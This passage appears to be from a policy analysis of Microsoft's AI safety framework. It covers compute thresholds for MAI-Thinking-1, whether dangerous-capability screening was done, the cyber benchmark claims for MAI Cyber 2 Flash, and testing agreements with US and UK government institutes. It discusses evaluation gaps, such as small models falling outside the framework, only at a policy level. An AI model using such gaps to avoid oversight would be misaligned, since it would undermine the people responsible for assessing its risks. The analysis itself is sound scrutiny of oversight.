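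The EU limit is the only one that the model's training computation comes close to. To reach it, reinforcement learning would have had to add about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43 percent of the earlier total. A model uses roughly two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six more to learn from it, so this corresponds to about 11 trillion tokens, a third as many as in the earlier phases. That is a lot, but Microsoft AI did reinforcement learning on a large scale. Its biggest job used 4,864 chips, compared with about 8,000 for pre-training, and the company trained three specialist models before combining them into one. If the computation for all three counts, the total could have passed the limit.

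Even then, Microsoft might not have had to test for dangerous capabilities, because MAI-Thinking-1 scored below its best competitors on most benchmarks. The screening covers six abilities, and Microsoft AI published scores relevant to all of them except, apparently, spatial understanding. Assessors with those scores would probably have stopped after the screening.

The framework therefore seems to have required very little for MAI-Thinking-1. This is consistent with its focus on frontier models. But Microsoft also says the framework "assesses Microsoft's most advanced AI models", and MAI-Thinking-1 was the company's leading in-house language model at the time. Readers of that statement would expect Microsoft to have checked the model for the tracked capabilities, or at least to have explained publicly why it didn't need to.

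Microsoft may also have screened the model without announcing it. A model that doesn't go on to the deeper assessment gets no risk level, so there would be no rating to publish.

### Later models

The models Microsoft released on 17 November 2026 are harder to dismiss as ordinary. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5's. It also claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGymE2E at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

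OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattack, so the second claim raises the question of whether Microsoft's model is as dangerous. Beating Astra on one benchmark doesn't show that it is, and Microsoft markets the model for defence. But attack and defence require overlapping skills, and a model that finds flaws this cheaply could let an attacker search far more software for the same money.

The framework might not apply to MAI Cyber 2 Flash either. If it is a small, specialised model, as its name and price suggest, it could fall below the legal computation limits and outside the definition of a general-purpose model. Microsoft could then advertise a model as better than Astra at a cyber task without having to rate its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Microsoft has promised to publish the rating if it did put the model through the deeper assessment. That rating would be far more informative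 than one for MAI-Thinking-1.

### The testing agreements with the US and UK

Microsoft has also agreed to let governments help with a kind of test that MAI-Thinking-1 apparently didn't get. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so CAISI could test for a dangerous ability directly instead of counting refusals.

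Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that American officials want to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before models are widely used. Their concern had grown in the preceding weeks because Anthropic's Mythos could help hackers.

Microsoft announced its agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) alongside one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that both agreements include testing its frontier models and their safeguards. With CAISI, it will also develop shared datasets and more systematic methods for attacking models in tests. With AISI, it will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots behave in sensitive conversations.

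ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes both agreements as arrangements for testing before release. Microsoft's own account is vaguer and doesn't commit the company to having either institute test every new model, or to delaying a release until the results are in. It also refers to "frontier models", so a model that Microsoft considers too weak for the framework might not reach the institutes either.

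Microsoft argues that governments must be involved in testing for national security risks because only government institutes and the agencies they work with have the necessary expertise. This may help explain why Microsoft AI left dangerous-capability tests out of its own programme. The argument is persuasive for some tests, such as judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons. It is weaker for cyberattack and biology, where OpenAI got useful results on Astra from Irregular and SecureBio, neither of which is a government body. The framework also makes Microsoft responsible for the deeper assessment, whoever helps with it.

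The agreements came less than a month before the version of MAI-Thinking-1 dated 1 June, which left little time for a government test. In the technical report, Microsoft AI names Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors as the independent testers, and doesn't mention CAISI or AISI in that role. Microsoft says it will "share what we learn" from the partnerships, but that doesn't commit it to publishing CAISI's or AISI's findings on any particular model.
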